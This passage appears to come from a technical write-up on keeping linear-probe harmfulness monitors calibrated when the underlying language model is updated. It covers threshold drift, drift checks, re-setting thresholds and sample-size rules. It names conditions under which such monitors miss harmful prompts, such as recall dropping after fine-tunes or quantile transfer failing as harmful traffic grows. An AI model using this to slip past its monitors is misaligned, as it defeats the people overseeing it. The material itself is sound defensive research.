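The kind of update doesn't reliably predict how the rate will change. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from a base model and used plain text, but in only two of the nine that mostly updated chat models and used their chat templates. Because the input format changed along with the kind of update, Shire and Kim can't separate the two effects. The direction of the change also depended on how they read the activations. When they used the last token of the template instead of averaging over the user's message, the rate didn't double in any of the second nine tests, and it fell by more than half in three.

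A short fine-tune can make a threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B with LoRA for 25 steps on general instructions, and at the worst layer the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target. Longer training didn't make the problem worse. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe had the same problem. Its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the first nine tests.

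### The two-moment model

As mentioned earlier, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, which statisticians call the first two moments, account for most of these changes. Let them be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the update only shifts and stretches the distribution, a score of x becomes μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀. This is at or above the threshold T when

x ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁)σ₀/σ₁

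The new false-positive rate is therefore the share of old scores at or above the value on the right. This step doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution. If the scores are also normally distributed, the rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)

With μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and the rate rises to 15%, which is about what happened to the Mistral probe.

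The same shift roughly accounts for that probe's recall. For normal scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.917 means the harmful mean is 1.96 standard deviations above the harmless one. The old threshold is then 0.37 standard deviations above the harmful mean, which gives a recall of 36%. If the harmful scores also rise by 1.3 standard deviations, recall becomes 82% while AUROC stays the same. Measured recall was 40% before the shift and 79% after it.

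How much a given shift matters depends on the target rate:

| Change in the harmless scores | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean rises by 0.5 standard deviations | 13% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| mean rises by 1.3 | 37% | 15% | 3.7% |
| mean falls by 1 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| spread grows by a fifth | 8.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

A rise of 1.3 multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by about 7, a rate of 1% by 15 and a rate of 0.1% by 37. The stricter the threshold, the larger the multiple, and the real updates show the same pattern. With a 5% target, the Mistral update multiplied the false-positive rate by only about five, and the rate doubled or halved in six of the 18 tests instead of 11. But a loose threshold can still add more false alarms in total, since going from 5% to 37% affects more prompts than going from 1% to 15%.

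Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second set of updates before scoring any of the test prompts. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false-positive rate in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for a version that allowed only a shift in the mean. Many of those rates were easy to match because they had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had moved, the full model succeeded in 77% and the shift alone in 41%, so the change in spread matters too. The model takes its means and standard deviations from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it explains the change after the fact. A developer who wants a warning has to estimate them on stored prompts.

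### Comparing the checks

Shire and Kim turned the model into a check that needs no new labels. The developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and computes

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

This ratio estimates the factor by which the false-positive rate has changed. If it is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the threshold needs attention. Real scores aren't normally distributed, but the resulting errors in the numerator and denominator partly cancel.

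They compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |
| estimated false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
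| direct count of alarms on stored prompts | 94% | 89% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. With 1,000 prompts it detects small shifts anywhere in the distribution, including many that hardly affect the top 1%. A developer who used it would investigate almost half of the harmless updates.

Comparing the activations doesn't solve the problem. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similar two models' activations are, was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the false-positive rate still tripled.

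With 1,000 or more stored prompts, counting alarms directly is the simplest good option. With fewer, the estimated rate has an advantage because it uses every score, not just the few near the threshold. At 200 prompts, where a 1% threshold depends on the top two scores, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold by running the same stored prompts through the updated model once. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score. The developer has to keep the prompts themselves, since their old scores aren't enough. The developer must also protect the prompts from tampering, because the threshold is only as reliable as they are.

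Shire and Kim re-set the threshold in nine tests, which brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Re-setting it with harmless prompts held out from the same datasets worked about as well, at 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Re-setting doesn't guarantee the old recall, because recall now depends on how well the updated model separates the classes. For the Mistral probe, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the re-set. On the second dataset, it fell from 71% to 63%. In the other tests, recall stayed close to its old value or rose.

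Realignment was much less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim tried it with the old threshold in 27 tests, the 18 described above and nine LoRA fine-tunes. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. One likely reason the ridge map did worse is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If the mapped scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones, their standard deviation is about 0.9 times as large. The old threshold is then 2.33/0.9 = 2.58 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

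A developer with no stored harmless prompts might use live traffic, which contains some harmful texts. Setting the threshold so that 1% of all traffic raises an alarm then makes the threshold too high. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and the class means are three standard deviations apart, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. More than half of the alarms come from harmful texts, so the false-positive rate is about 0.4% instead of 1%, and recall is 63% instead of 75%. Reading the 30 or so highest-scoring texts out of 1,000 and removing the harmful ones corrects most of the error, because lower-scoring texts don't affect the threshold.

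Quantile transfer sets the new threshold without anyone reading the traffic. The developer chooses it so that the same share of traffic scores above the threshold after the update as before. When 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after, Shire and Kim measured false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%. The method works worst when users start sending more harmful prompts, because it raises the threshold to offset the extra high scores, just as it would if the update had raised the scores.

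### Harmless texts that match the traffic

A threshold can also be wrong because the harmless texts used to set it are too easy to classify. In the earlier example from Alpman and Altun, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset flagged 27% of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe moved from another model flagged 31%, so the move caused only a small part of the excess over 5%.

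Alpman and Altun then set the threshold on XSTest itself, dividing its 250 safe prompts at random into 125 for setting it and 125 for testing, and repeating this 100 times. The false-positive rate was now typically 5%, as it should be for any probe when both halves come from the same source. The probes differed in how many unsafe prompts they caught at that rate:

| Probe | Recall at about 5% false positives |
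|---|---|
| moved, mean-difference | 81% |
| moved, logistic | 51% |
| target's own, mean-difference | 86% |
| target's own, logistic | 81% |

The two moved probes had AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.90, but their recall differed by 30 percentage points, so a developer should compare probes at the false-positive rate that the monitor will use.

Re-setting a threshold after a model update also depends on well-matched data. *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous conference submission described by Shire and Kim, tracked thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate through several stages of post-training. Re-setting them on harmless inputs restored the 5% rate only when those inputs came from the same population as the ones used to validate the original threshold.

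An update can also raise false alarms more on some kinds of harmless text than on others. At one layer, the old threshold flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts before the Mistral update and 48% after it. Replacing Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini doubled the share of XSTest's safe prompts that were flagged, but raised the false-positive rate on the ordinary harmless prompts by only 17%. A stored set of only everyday requests would not have revealed this difference. If a known share of the traffic is medical or security questions, the stored prompts should include the same share, and the developer can also count the alarms on them separately.

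### How many harmless prompts to keep

If the true false-positive rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent harmless prompts raise no alarm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 such prompts raise no alarm, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but we can't tell whether it is 0.9% or 0.1%.

With 10 alarms in 1,000 prompts, the exact 95% interval for the rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. The range is wide because the estimate depends on only ten events. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the sample size. For n prompts and a true rate p, an approximate 95% interval extends

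2√(p(1 − p)/n)

on each side. Setting this equal to rp, where r is the acceptable relative error, and ignoring the factor 1 − p for small p gives

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

| Target rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 | 1,280 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

The expected number of alarms, n times p, is 16, 64 or 400, whatever the target rate. A developer can therefore judge an estimate by the number of false alarms behind it. Berlin's own test had 13 false alarms among 139,315 legitimate credit card transactions. The measured rate of 0.0093% was close to the target of 0.01%, but its 95% interval ran from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

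These numbers apply to independent prompts. If 1,000 prompts come from 100 customers, ten from each, and alarms on two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 360 independent prompts.

Setting a threshold adds a second source of error. If a developer uses the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the alarm rate on those prompts is 1% by construction, but the rate on new prompts will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and will exceed 1% nearly half the time. Tong, Feng and Li warn about this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), and set the threshold at a higher-ranked score so that the true rate stays below its limit with high probability.

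The calculation uses the binomial distribution. Using the k-th highest of n harmless scores as the threshold gives a true rate above α with probability

P(fewer than k successes in n trials, each with probability α)

For n = 1,000 and α = 1%, this is 46% at the tenth-highest score and 2.9% at the fifth-highest. The strictest choice is the highest score, where the probability is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample size in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019):

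n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the minimum is 299 prompts. A developer with fewer can't guarantee a rate below 1% at this confidence, even by setting the threshold at the highest score.

The guarantee lowers recall. In the two-dimensional example, a false-positive rate of exactly 1% gives a recall of 75%. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores typically gives a rate of 0.5% and a recall of 66%, while using the highest of 299 gives 0.3% and 61%. Alpman and Altun saw a larger loss with only 125 prompts and a 1% target. A somewhat weaker guarantee, which controls the rate on average over possible samples, lowered their moved probe's recall from 70% to 48%. For most monitors, it is probably better to aim for the target rate itself and correct the threshold as harmless traffic accumulates. The guarantee is more useful when each alarm blocks a user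 automatically.

The right false-positive rate also depends on how rare harmful texts are. One of Alpman and Altun's moved probes caught 85% of prompt injections at a 1% false-positive rate. If injections make up 1% of traffic, 46% of its alarms are correct. If they make up 0.1%, the share falls to 8%. The second case may require a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and measuring that rate to within 50% takes 16,000 harmless prompts, compared with 1,600 for a 1% rate.

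Some companies use several thresholds, perhaps logging prompts at a 10% false-positive rate, alerting a reviewer at 1% and blocking at 0.1%. Berlin converts raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 means 0.1%, and refits the conversion on harmless examples for every release. Downstream systems can keep their thresholds when the model changes. In the credit card test, the conversion was fitted on about 60,000 legitimate transactions, and the false-positive rates on new transactions were within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the 10% and 1% thresholds would be usable, but the 0.1% threshold would depend on a single prompt.

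### How many harmful prompts to keep

Harmless prompts can't show how many harmful ones the probe misses. Recall is usually a larger number than the false-positive rate, so far fewer examples give a useful estimate. These are exact 95% intervals:

| Measured recall | With 20 positives | With 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27–73% | 40–60% |
| 80% | 56–94% | 71–87% |
| 100% | 83–100% | 96–100% |

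With 20 positives, the intervals for recalls of 50% and 80% overlap, so a developer couldn't be confident that the moved logistic and mean-difference probes in the XSTest comparison differ in recall. With 100 positives, the intervals don't overlap.

Twenty positives can still be enough to detect a severe failure. The Mistral chat update cut recall from 74% to 37%. If a developer had tested the probe on 20 positives after the update and investigated if it flagged ten or fewer, they would have had a 93% chance of detecting the drop. Had recall stayed at 74%, the chance of a false warning would have been 2%. Running the same 20 prompts through the old model as well makes the comparison more precise, because differences in prompt difficulty then affect both results and cancel out.

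The intervals describe recall at one fixed threshold, so they leave out the uncertainty in the threshold. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts usually gives a recall between 66% and 81% with the same probe and harmful prompts. Once a developer has about 100 harmful prompts, this uncertainty is about as large as the uncertainty shown in the table. Collecting more harmless prompts to set the threshold is then usually easier than finding another 100 harmful ones.
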